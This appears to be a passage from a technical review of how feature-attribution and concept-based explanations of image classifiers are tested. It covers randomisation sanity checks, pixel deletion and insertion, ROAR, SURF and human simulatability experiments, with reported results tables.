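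*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a similar conflict for rankings of correlated input features. Equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders, so no single ranking that places one above the other can be faithful to all of these models. The proof concerns models, but the same reasoning appears to apply to equally good dictionaries whose matching concepts have scores of opposite sign.

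NMF has a unique solution under strict conditions. Suppose k concepts rebuild the activations exactly and fewer could not. Suppose also that each concept appears alone in at least one image and has at least one neuron that responds to no other concept. Any other dictionary of k non-negative concepts that rebuilds the activations exactly is related to the first by an invertible matrix M. Every entry of M must be non-negative because of the single-concept images, and every entry of M⁻¹ must be non-negative because of the single-concept neurons. M can therefore only reorder and rescale the concepts, which leaves their contributions unchanged. The activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) meet both conditions, so "head" and "grass" are the only solution, whereas the activations (4, 3) and (3, 4) don't meet them.

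Principal component analysis has a unique solution, apart from the signs of the vectors, whenever no two components account for the same amount of variation.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually have more concepts than the layer has neurons, so uniqueness has to come from sparsity. Suppose the dictionary of concept vectors is fixed, each activation uses at most s of them, and no vector in any group of 2s is a weighted sum of the others. Then each activation has only one such set of coefficients. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s vectors that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out. The dictionary itself is unique only if the data also include enough examples of different combinations of concepts.

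The archetypal SAE requires concept vectors to be averages of real activations, which can also make the solution unique. If the activations are (4, 3) and (3, 4), the concepts must be averages of these two vectors and must rebuild both without negative coefficients. Only (4, 3) and (3, 4) themselves meet both conditions. If the network had in fact combined "head" and "grass" in every image, the unique solution would be two mixtures of those concepts.

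All these uniqueness proofs except the one for principal component analysis assume exact reconstruction. Real dictionaries leave part of the activation unexplained, and training may stop at a suboptimal solution. SAEs trained from different starting values learn different concepts, but this could be because several dictionaries are equally good or because training failed to find the best one.

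## What tests on models show

Tests can reveal faults that no axiom rules out. Unlike a proof, which holds for every network that meets its conditions, a test covers only the networks and images that someone tried. Researchers have no correct explanation to compare with, so they destroy what the network has learned, build images in which only one region can matter, remove the parts that an explanation marks as important, or try to rebuild the output from the explanation.

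### Randomising the weights

An edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network at all. As Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), its output looks much like some popular heatmaps. They proposed a test that an edge detector would fail:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
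3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

If a method depends on what the network has learned, its heatmap should change greatly when the network's weights are randomised. In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

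The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed on every network and dataset tested, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by a Grad-CAM map. Their heatmaps barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomized.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the original and new scores, which compares how they order the pixels, fell to about zero almost immediately when the scores kept their signs, though it stayed well above zero for absolute values.

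A four-pixel example shows how randomizing a model's weights can change the signs in an attribution map while the map still marks the same pixels. Suppose the pixel values are (1, 1, 0, 0), as in a white digit on a black background. For a linear model with weights (2, −1, 3, 1), gradient times input gives (2, −1, 0, 0). With the random weights (−1, 2, 1, −2), it gives (−1, 2, 0, 0). The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs and 0.78 with absolute values. Both maps mark the same two pixels because multiplying by the input sets the background to zero whatever the weights are. A viewer who looked only at the brightness of the maps would miss the change in signs.

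Adebayo and colleagues also trained a large network on randomised labels. It memorised them, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted parts of the image that would look plausible to a person.

A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to random weights. It also noted that the result depends on how the random weights are drawn, and suggested that randomisation may add noise to the gradients by making the network less smooth.

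### What the randomisation test rewards

Noise is a problem for this test because a noisy heatmap passes easily. One of the similarity measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two heatmaps, A and B. If the patches have the same average brightness, it is

SSIM = (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is negligible. A covariance of 0.8 gives an SSIM of 0.8, and two patches of independent noise give 0. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get the best possible score.

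Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argue that it helps explain why the gradient, which tends to be noisy, does so well.

Their second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, nothing above them can respond to it either. An accurate heatmap should leave the patch blank before and after randomisation, so the two maps have to be somewhat similar. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of a VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) still marked the outline of a fish and the fingers holding it as relevant, and the lake behind them as irrelevant.

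Networks with skip connections change even less when one layer is randomised. A skip connection copies an activation past a layer and adds it to the layer's output, so randomising the layer replaces only part of the sum. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated. A heatmap that changed completely would have exaggerated the difference between the original and randomised networks.

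Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which replaced the highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy of the image. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the randomisation results. Occlusion has problems of its own, so the conflict doesn't show which test is right, but a good score on one test doesn't imply a good score on the other.

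The case against guided backpropagation is weaker than it was in 2018, but part of it remains. Intact lower layers cannot explain why the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when the whole network was randomized. Total insensitivity to the weights is still a warning sign, but small differences in SSIM are not a good basis for ranking methods.

### Images with a known answer

The test images can also be the reason a heatmap changes little when the network is randomised. An image from MNIST contains only a handwritten digit, so a trained network should produce a heatmap of the digit, and a random network may well do the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the method then can't be judged by how similar the two heatmaps are. They call the choice of task a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which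 images the test uses.

They designed tasks in which the correct heatmap is known and should differ from that of a random network. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation each marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

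The other task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a first group of five classes, such as "espresso" and "banana", and the other from a second group of five, such as "baboon" and "payphone". The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so the other photograph contained no information about it. After a ResNet18 was trained on this task, both methods marked only the photograph from the first group. On a random network, and on the pretrained network before it learned the task, they marked both photographs.

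Guided backpropagation therefore responds to what a network has learned, at least when the task forces the network to ignore part of the image. But Yona and Greenfeld present only example heatmaps and don't measure the effect over many images. The ResNet18 was also only about 77% accurate, so it may sometimes have relied on the wrong photograph. In those cases, a heatmap that marked the baboon would have been correct.

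Planted features have other limits. They show which region should matter but not which parts of it, so a heatmap could cover the espresso cup for the wrong reason. In the task with the added shapes, "no shape" was the correct answer for some pictures, and it isn't clear which pixels a heatmap should mark for an absence. A method that finds a rectangle beside a digit may still fail when the evidence is spread across a natural scene. The collages used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same advantage, that the objects are known, and the same limitation.

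Researchers sometimes test attributions on ordinary photographs by comparing them with object outlines drawn by people. This is much weaker evidence, because the network may not rely on the object. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a language model that answered multiple-choice questions about a text with 65.7% accuracy. Given only the text and the options, without the question, the model still chose the same answer 64% of the time. Any person would mark the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of this model would often give it little weight.

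### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most common tests for ordinary photographs are pixel deletion and pixel insertion. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and an insertion test adds them first to a black or blurred background. The test score is the average class probability over the steps, which for a good attribution should be low in deletion and high in insertion. For example, if three insertion steps give probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is 0.6.

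The two tests can rank methods in opposite orders. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) measured both scores on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Some of their results for a ResNet50 are below.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
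| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |

Integrated Gradients is by far the best of these five methods at deletion and the worst at insertion, while Grad-CAM is the best at insertion and the worst at deletion. The shape of the heatmaps probably explains much of this. Grad-CAM marks connected areas, which remain recognisable on a black background. Integrated Gradients marks scattered pixels, so blacking them out damages the whole picture, but showing them alone produces little more than coloured dots.

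Blacking out pixels in a photograph produces an off-manifold input, one unlike real photographs. If the predicted probability falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the black specks may have confused the network. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, add that replacing a feature with a common value such as zero may not fully remove it and may affect other features. They also cite an attack in which a model relies on an undesirable feature for realistic inputs but behaves differently on altered ones, so explanations that depend on altered inputs miss the feature.

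Both objections also apply to tests that delete concepts, although off-manifold activations matter less at the penultimate layer, where the logits are linear. A bigger problem is that published scores are hard to compare, because developers of concept methods have each used a different test. According to Kumar and Ahuja, ACE replaces a concept's pixels with grey, CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero, and another method removes the weights associated with the concept.

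### The choice of replacement decides the winner

A deletion test measures importance by removing part of the input and recording the change in the output. Occlusion computes its scores the same way. Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not how faithful they are to the model. If they are right, each method should do best in the test that most resembles it.

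They checked this on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using three attribution methods for words:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output.
- Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives and averages the results.
- HEDGE blanks out the other words and checks how confident the model remains.

The first two tests modify the 20% of words with the highest scores. The third blanks out the words with low scores. Higher values are better on every test.

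| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Blank out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. The experiment used one language model, and some of the margins are small, but the same argument applies to images. A method that compares an image with a black baseline has an advantage if the test also replaces pixels with black. To show that a ranking is not just a result of the chosen replacement, researchers have to repeat the test with several replacements and find the same order.

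### Retraining on the altered images

ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a 2018 test, deals with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, then train a new network on the altered training images, so blank patches are a normal part of its training data. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels must have carried information about the classes.

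However, the heatmaps came from the original network, not the new one. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their muzzles, and a method correctly gives the muzzle the highest score. After the researchers remove all the muzzles, the new network can learn to recognise dogs by their ears and reach the same accuracy, so the correct heatmap would fail the test.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method always marks the whole dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped blank that the new network can learn to recognise. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the classes remains in the data, not how a particular network used it. It also requires training a new network for each method and each share of removed pixels. Six methods and five shares would take 30 training runs, or more if the researchers repeat each one to average out random variation.

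### The same output by another route

A network may reach the right output on a masked image in a different way than it does on the full image. To show this, Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), a method that optimizes directly for a high insertion score. It uses gradient descent to adjust a nested series of masks so that the visible parts of the image raise the class's logit as much as possible.

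EQO reached an insertion score of 0.849 on the ResNet50, above Grad-CAM's 0.563, but its heatmaps were fragmented and noisy. When Zhang and McMillan applied the same kind of optimisation to a completely black image, the ResNet50 predicted the requested class 97% of the time. Since the image contained nothing to begin with, the patterns that produced these predictions came from the optimisation.

They then tested whether the masked images depended on the same internal channels as the original photograph:

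1. Run the original image and switch off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the class probability most.
2. Stop when the probability falls below half of its original value.
3. Repeat the insertion test with those channels switched off.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one to obtain the ratio ρ.

For EQO, ρ was 0.79 on a VGG16 and 0.82 on the ResNet50, so about four fifths of its score did not depend on the channels that mattered most for the original image. For the established methods that Zhang and McMillan list, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46. By design, the original photograph keeps a little under half of its probability when the channels are off. A masked image that used the same channels should give a similar ratio, so these lower values do not indicate the same problem. Switching off an equal number of random channels hardly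 changed the scores.

The finding is strong evidence that a high insertion score doesn't prove faithfulness. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM or RISE have misled people in this way, because the effect came from a method designed to maximise the score. EQO's deletion score was poor, at 0.207, so using both tests together would have raised suspicion.

Zhang and McMillan also offer a remedy called ClipGrad. Unlike EQO, which adjusts the masks, ClipGrad discards any part of a gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The stricter version reduced the insertion score to 0.590, ρ to 0.42, and the success rate on black images to 0.1%. Its insertion score was still slightly better than Grad-CAM's.

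The ratio depends on which layer the channels come from and when the search stops. Switching channels off can also create unnatural activations. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked patch tokens instead of channels. EQO's ratio was then 0.453, slightly better than AttnLRP's 0.467, so the ratio did not separate the two methods. The black-image test still exposed EQO, with a success rate of 99.5%. All the experiments used black, blurred or plain-coloured backgrounds, and more realistic replacements might allow fewer other routes.

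### Disagreement between methods and between networks

Some studies compare explanations with one another instead of with a correct answer. The best-known result, mentioned earlier, is that the rank correlation between methods is low. Sarpong and Commey cite this result from Krishna and colleagues, who named it the "disagreement problem".

A low rank correlation between two methods can exaggerate the practical difference between them. For example, if two methods rank ten features, agree on the top three in order, and rank the other seven in opposite orders, their rank correlation is only 0.32. A user who looked only at the top three would still see identical explanations. However, the choice of method could change the result for a user who reports a single heatmap.

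Another test compares the explanations of similar inputs. Ju and colleagues describe an attack on LIME and Integrated Gradients that changed, on average, less than 10% of the words in a sentence. The model's prediction stayed the same, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell by more than 20%. The attack's developers concluded that the two methods were fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have reached the same answer in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation should change. With only two possible labels, even a model that guessed at random would give the same answer half the time.

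Attributions can also differ between networks when the method stays the same. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people found 1,367 AI-generated images. They trained ten versions of each predictor and explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking. The heatmaps were mostly stable across versions built on the same network but generally agreed only weakly across different networks, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well.

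Each heatmap could be faithful to its own network, so this doesn't count against the attribution methods. But it undermines one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. It also means a heatmap from an accurate network is poor evidence of what people look at when they judge an image.

### SURF: rebuilding the output from the explanation

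Kumar and Ahuja test a concept-based explanation by using it to predict the network's output and measuring the error, without removing anything. They call this approach Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) in their paper at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR.

SURF combines the concepts for a class and their importance scores in the simplest way available. If uᵢₖ is the coefficient of concept k from the dictionary for class i, and αᵢₖ is that concept's importance, the predicted logit is

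ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁uᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂uᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖuᵢₖ,

plus the network's constant for the class. This formula has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it should be simple because it stands for the mental calculation that a person would need to get from the explanation to the prediction.

The formula matches the form of the last layer. Suppose a class has the weights (3, 4). A perfect explanation needs only one concept, the direction (0.6, 0.8), with an importance of 5, the length of the weight vector. For the activation (2, 1), the coefficient is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the predicted logit is 5 × 2 = 10. The network computes the same logit, 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10.

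SURF measures two errors over all classes. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual logits. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the explanation predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the probability error is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

### A sanity check for faithfulness measures

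Two earlier measures also predict the output from the concepts, but without using the importance scores. ICE's measure, which Kumar and Ahuja call ICE-Eval, rebuilds the activation from the coefficients and passes it through the network's last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network, here with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activation.

Kumar and Ahuja compared the three measures on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset with 101 classes. They started with a perfect explanation made from the last layer's weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally replaced the concept vectors as well. A sound measure should give worse results at each step.

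| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Eval: same top class as the network | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE-Eval: probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure: same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF: same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Random importances got a perfect score on ICE-Eval, so a good ICE-Eval score is no evidence that a method's importance scores are right. On the ConceptSHAP measure, the perfect explanation scored far below the random one. The extra network this measure uses may have trained badly for the perfect explanation, but that risk is also a reason to avoid measures that need training.

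Only SURF got worse at each step. However, its probability error hardly distinguishes an explanation that predicts the network's top class 97.5% of the time from one that almost never does. This is probably because importances between 0 and 1 can easily make all the predicted logits too small. Suppose the network gives one of 101 classes a logit of 10 and the rest 0, so that class has a probability of 99.5%. If an explanation gives that class a logit of 1 and the rest 0, it predicts the same top class, but with a probability of only 2.6%, so the error is 0.97.

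### Results for seven concept methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven published methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. Besides the methods already described, they tested CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition, and MCD, which represents each concept by several directions instead of a single vector. HU-MCD is a version of MCD that finds concepts in image segments. The SAE learned 505 concepts, five for each of the 101 classes, but shared them among all the classes and used five at a time.

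| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation of outputs | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

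They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. Even the SAE gets about a fifth of the probability wrong, and the rank correlations are low, which means that the explanations put most of the classes in the wrong order.

CRAFT's probability error is 0.878, nearly the same as the 0.883 for a random explanation, and its logit error is no better than the random explanation's 3.17. Yet CRAFT picks the network's top class 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation. So its concepts contain a lot of information about the class, but the size of its predicted logits is probably wrong.

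The importance scores could cause this. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, CRAFT's importances were its usual Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, and ICE's were TCAV scores, which are shares of images. Multiplying either by a coefficient doesn't give a value in logit units. Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances for MCD and HU-MCD from the classifier's weights, which gives the right units, and both methods had smaller errors. The supplement gives no formula for the SAE's importances. The ranking reflects the importance scores as well as the concepts, so it doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts are as uninformative as random ones.

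Results on other networks support the general finding but not every detail of the ranking. The SAE had the lowest errors on a VGG11 and an Inception v3, with probability errors of 0.567 and 0.226. On the VGG11, it matched the network's top class only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE. The best method depends on whether a user cares about the top class or the whole output.

For a network that predicts facial attributes, such as whether a person wears glasses, MCD had the lowest error and matched the network's predictions 96.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the SAE and 19.6% for CRAFT. CRAFT did worse than random guessing, probably in part because its coefficients and Sobol indices are never negative, which makes it hard to predict that an attribute is absent.

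For a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE's predictions differed from the transformer's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The transformer's own error was 5.14 years. CRAFT and ICE could not be applied because they require non-negative activations.

### SURF and the optimality theorems

According to the optimality theorems, gradient times input and three other concept scores are the best possible at the penultimate layer, yet SURF finds shortcomings in every method at that layer. These results are compatible because the theorems concern the order and relative size of the concepts' contributions to one logit, computed from the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation, while SURF compares the explanation's predictions with the network's actual output for every class.

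They also use the word "importance" for different quantities. In the earlier example, "wheel", "headlight" and "grass" have coefficients of 2, 1 and 5, and their effects per unit on the "sports car" logit are 1.5, 2 and −0.5. Multiplying each coefficient by its effect gives contributions of 3, 2 and −2.5, which add up to 2.5.

| Scores used as importances in SURF | Calculation | Predicted logit |
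|---|---|---|
| Gradient (effect per unit) | 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input (contribution) | 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 2.5 × 5 | −4.5 |

SURF multiplies each importance by the coefficient. The contributions already include it, so SURF counts it twice and the prediction is wrong. The gradient ranks the concepts badly in a deletion test but predicts the rebuilt logit exactly. So neither a low SURF error nor an optimal deletion order guarantees the other.

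SURF can also detect errors caused by what the dictionary leaves out, which deletion tests on the rebuilt activation miss. SURF is more relevant for checking whether the listed concepts account for the prediction, while the theorems are more relevant for finding which of those concepts matters most.

### Where SURF is too strict and where it does not apply

SURF is demanding for methods that learn a separate dictionary for each class. To predict all 101 logits for a photograph of a dog, such a method has to describe the dog in terms of sports-car concepts, minivan concepts and so on. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the weights for "sports car" are (1.5, −2), and the sports-car dictionary contains only the concept (1, 0), with an importance of 1.5. For a sports car with activation (4, 0), the predicted logit is 6, which is exact. For a dog with activation (0, 4), the concept's coefficient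 is 0, so the predicted logit is also 0, but the actual logit is −8.

Kumar and Ahuja consider this mismatch one of the two main causes of the large errors. The other is that most of the methods do not try to account for the whole logit. The mismatch would hardly matter to a user who sees only the explanation for the predicted class, but it matters more to someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another, because that choice depends on both classes' logits.

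Five concepts per class is also a small number, but adding more did not reliably help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. MCD overtook HU-MCD as the number grew, although HU-MCD's developers had reported that HU-MCD was more faithful, based on a deletion test. Each MCD concept contains several directions, so five MCD concepts give a person more to take in than five single vectors.

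SURF does not measure whether people can understand the concepts, which Kumar and Ahuja recommend testing separately. It also currently applies only to the final layer, because earlier layers affect the logits through non-linear functions that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Adapting SURF to those earlier layers, where concepts are often less blended, remains future work.

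## What experiments with people show

A faithful explanation may still be useless to its reader. Researchers often measure usefulness by simulatability, which is how well someone who has studied a model's explanations can predict its outputs on new inputs. For example, a person who realises that a network recognises wolves by the surrounding snow can predict that it will label a husky in the snow "wolf".

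### Learning to predict a network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heatmap in this way. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening. There were three scenarios:

- **Bias.** A network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
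- **An expert strategy.** A network sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape.
- **Errors.** A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Each participant studied five images with the network's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new images. They did this three times with different images. In each scenario, six groups of about 30 people also saw a heatmap with each of the five images, and each group's heatmaps came from a different method. A seventh group saw no explanation. An eighth group, the control, saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each image, made by a program that did not use the network. This control checks whether any coloured map makes people pay more attention. Nobody saw a heatmap during the tests, because it might have given away the answer.

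In the husky and fox scenarios, half of the network's predictions were wrong, so anyone who simply named the correct animal would score 50%. The leaf scenario had no such safeguard because Colin and colleagues did not expect participants to know any botany.

The table gives the percentage of the network's predictions that people guessed correctly, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

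| Training condition | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Control map | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85* | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83* | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74* | 85* | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75* | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82* | 83 | 54 |

Heatmaps helped most with the biased network, where Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The gains were smaller for the leaves, where people learned a good deal without any explanation. None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues note that a 2020 study by Shen and Huang also found attribution methods unhelpful on ImageNet.

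They call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one with a significant benefit in two scenarios, though the best method depended on the task. They suggest that plain gradients did poorly on the huskies because a large area of background breaks up into noisy specks in a gradient map. The leaf network seemed to rely on veins and edges, fine details that a gradient map can show.

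Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak. The control group did slightly worse than the group without explanations in two scenarios and slightly better in the third.

### Why heatmaps failed on the foxes

The heatmaps for the fox network may have failed because they were unfaithful. Colin and colleagues checked this with the pixel deletion test, but the scores did not explain the failure. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

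This result is better evidence against using the deletion score to predict usefulness than it is evidence that faithfulness makes an explanation less useful. Each scenario included only six methods, and the deletion test favours scattered pixels, which are hard for a person to interpret.

Another possible reason is that the heatmaps were too complicated. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity from how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others.

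They favour the explanation that heatmaps show "where" but not "what". Location is nearly enough for the huskies, because anyone who looks at the marked background will see snow or grass. But a fox's marked ear could matter for its width, its length or the shape of its tip, so location is not enough there.

To test this idea, they used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the regions that heatmaps marked in the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were. The marked regions of the two foxes looked very similar for every method.

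This correlation covers only three tasks, which also differed in the network, the images and how much people already knew. Perhaps the fox network's mistakes followed no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people the missing "what" and testing whether they get better at predicting the fox network.

### Trust and mistaken readings

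People can use explanations for more than predicting what a network will do. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied people who classified images with the help of an AI system. On ImageNet, showing people heatmaps was no more effective than showing them the most similar training images. On a harder task with dog breeds, people who had the system's help and its heatmaps did worse than the system alone.

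The comparison with the system alone does not isolate the effect of the heatmap, because people who know little about dog breeds may overrule a correct prediction whatever explanation they see. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people and the system performed together, much as Colin and colleagues found for the prediction task.

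*HIVE* (2021) describes experiments with nearly 1,000 people on four methods, including Grad-CAM. Explanations made participants trust predictions more, even wrong ones, and did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In one task, according to Colin and colleagues, participants saw four predictions with their explanations and had to pick the correct one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the questions in these experiments because people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that the questions did not reflect how prototype-based classifiers work. These networks compare parts of an image with stored examples, and *HIVE* hid the similarity values that determine their predictions. The second objection does not apply to the results for Grad-CAM.

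In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues tested how people read heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption printed in the image, so that a network could learn to rely on either the object or the caption. To find out which one each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. They showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

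The TCAV scores agreed with the accuracy check. However, the participants saw only heatmaps, so the experiment does not show that people would have done better with concept scores.

### Concepts with and without maps

Fel and colleagues used the same three scenarios to test CRAFT. One group saw only the concepts for each class, and another also saw where each concept appeared in the training images. A third group saw concepts from ACE. The training and tests followed Colin and colleagues' procedure, with no explanations during the tests.

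The next table gives the average percentage of correct guesses, with the number of people in the three new groups in brackets. The best heatmap is the one that scored highest in each scenario: Grad-CAM for the huskies, SmoothGrad for the leaves and the gradient for the foxes.

| Training condition | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Best heatmap | 82 | 85 | 60 |
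| ACE concepts | 71 (22) | 79 (24) | 47 (31) |
| CRAFT concepts | 85 (22) | 85 (31) | 53 (26) |
| CRAFT concepts and maps | 94 (32) | 86 (32) | 52 (22) |

For the huskies, CRAFT's concepts alone did about as well as Grad-CAM, and adding the maps raised accuracy by 10 points. For the leaves, CRAFT's concepts without maps, its concepts with maps and the best heatmap all scored within about two points of one another.

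The fox results fit poorly with the idea that heatmaps fail because they omit the "what". Concepts should have helped most in this scenario, yet all three concept groups scored lower than the group without explanations and every heatmap group. CRAFT's concepts may have been too broad to describe the differences between the two foxes. The concept "ear", for instance, gives no more information about the shape of an ear than a heatmap does. Another possible explanation is that the network's errors followed no learnable rule.

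### Whether to use both

Fel and colleagues compared heatmaps alone, concepts alone, and concepts with maps. Only the husky scenario clearly supports the advice to use both.

The size of the groups matters here because Fel and colleagues printed no significance tests with these comparisons, although they describe the improvement as significant in two scenarios. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between groups of 22 and 32 people would then be about 4 points. The benefit of adding maps for the huskies would be more than twice that, but the difference of less than two points for the leaves could easily be chance. (The three new groups for the huskies add up to 76 people, though the paper gives a total of 84.)

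The comparison also has several confounds:

- The scores for heatmaps and for no explanation are identical to those in the study by Colin and colleagues. Fel and colleagues tested the concept groups separately, so the people or the conditions may have differed.
- The heatmaps explained individual images, while the concepts described a whole class. An advantage for concepts could come from that broader view instead of from the concepts themselves.
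- People who saw concepts and maps had more material to study than people who saw only one of them.
- The maps in the combined condition showed where CRAFT had found each concept. No group saw a list of concepts together with an ordinary heatmap for the prediction.

The last of these matters most to anyone who wants to combine two existing tools. The husky result supports showing people where a concept appears, but it doesn't show that pairing a Grad-CAM map with a separate list of concepts would work as well.

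A fairer test would assign people at random, during the same period, to see no explanation, an ordinary heatmap, concepts alone, or both. Another group could see concepts with maps from an unrelated program, to check whether the locations helped.

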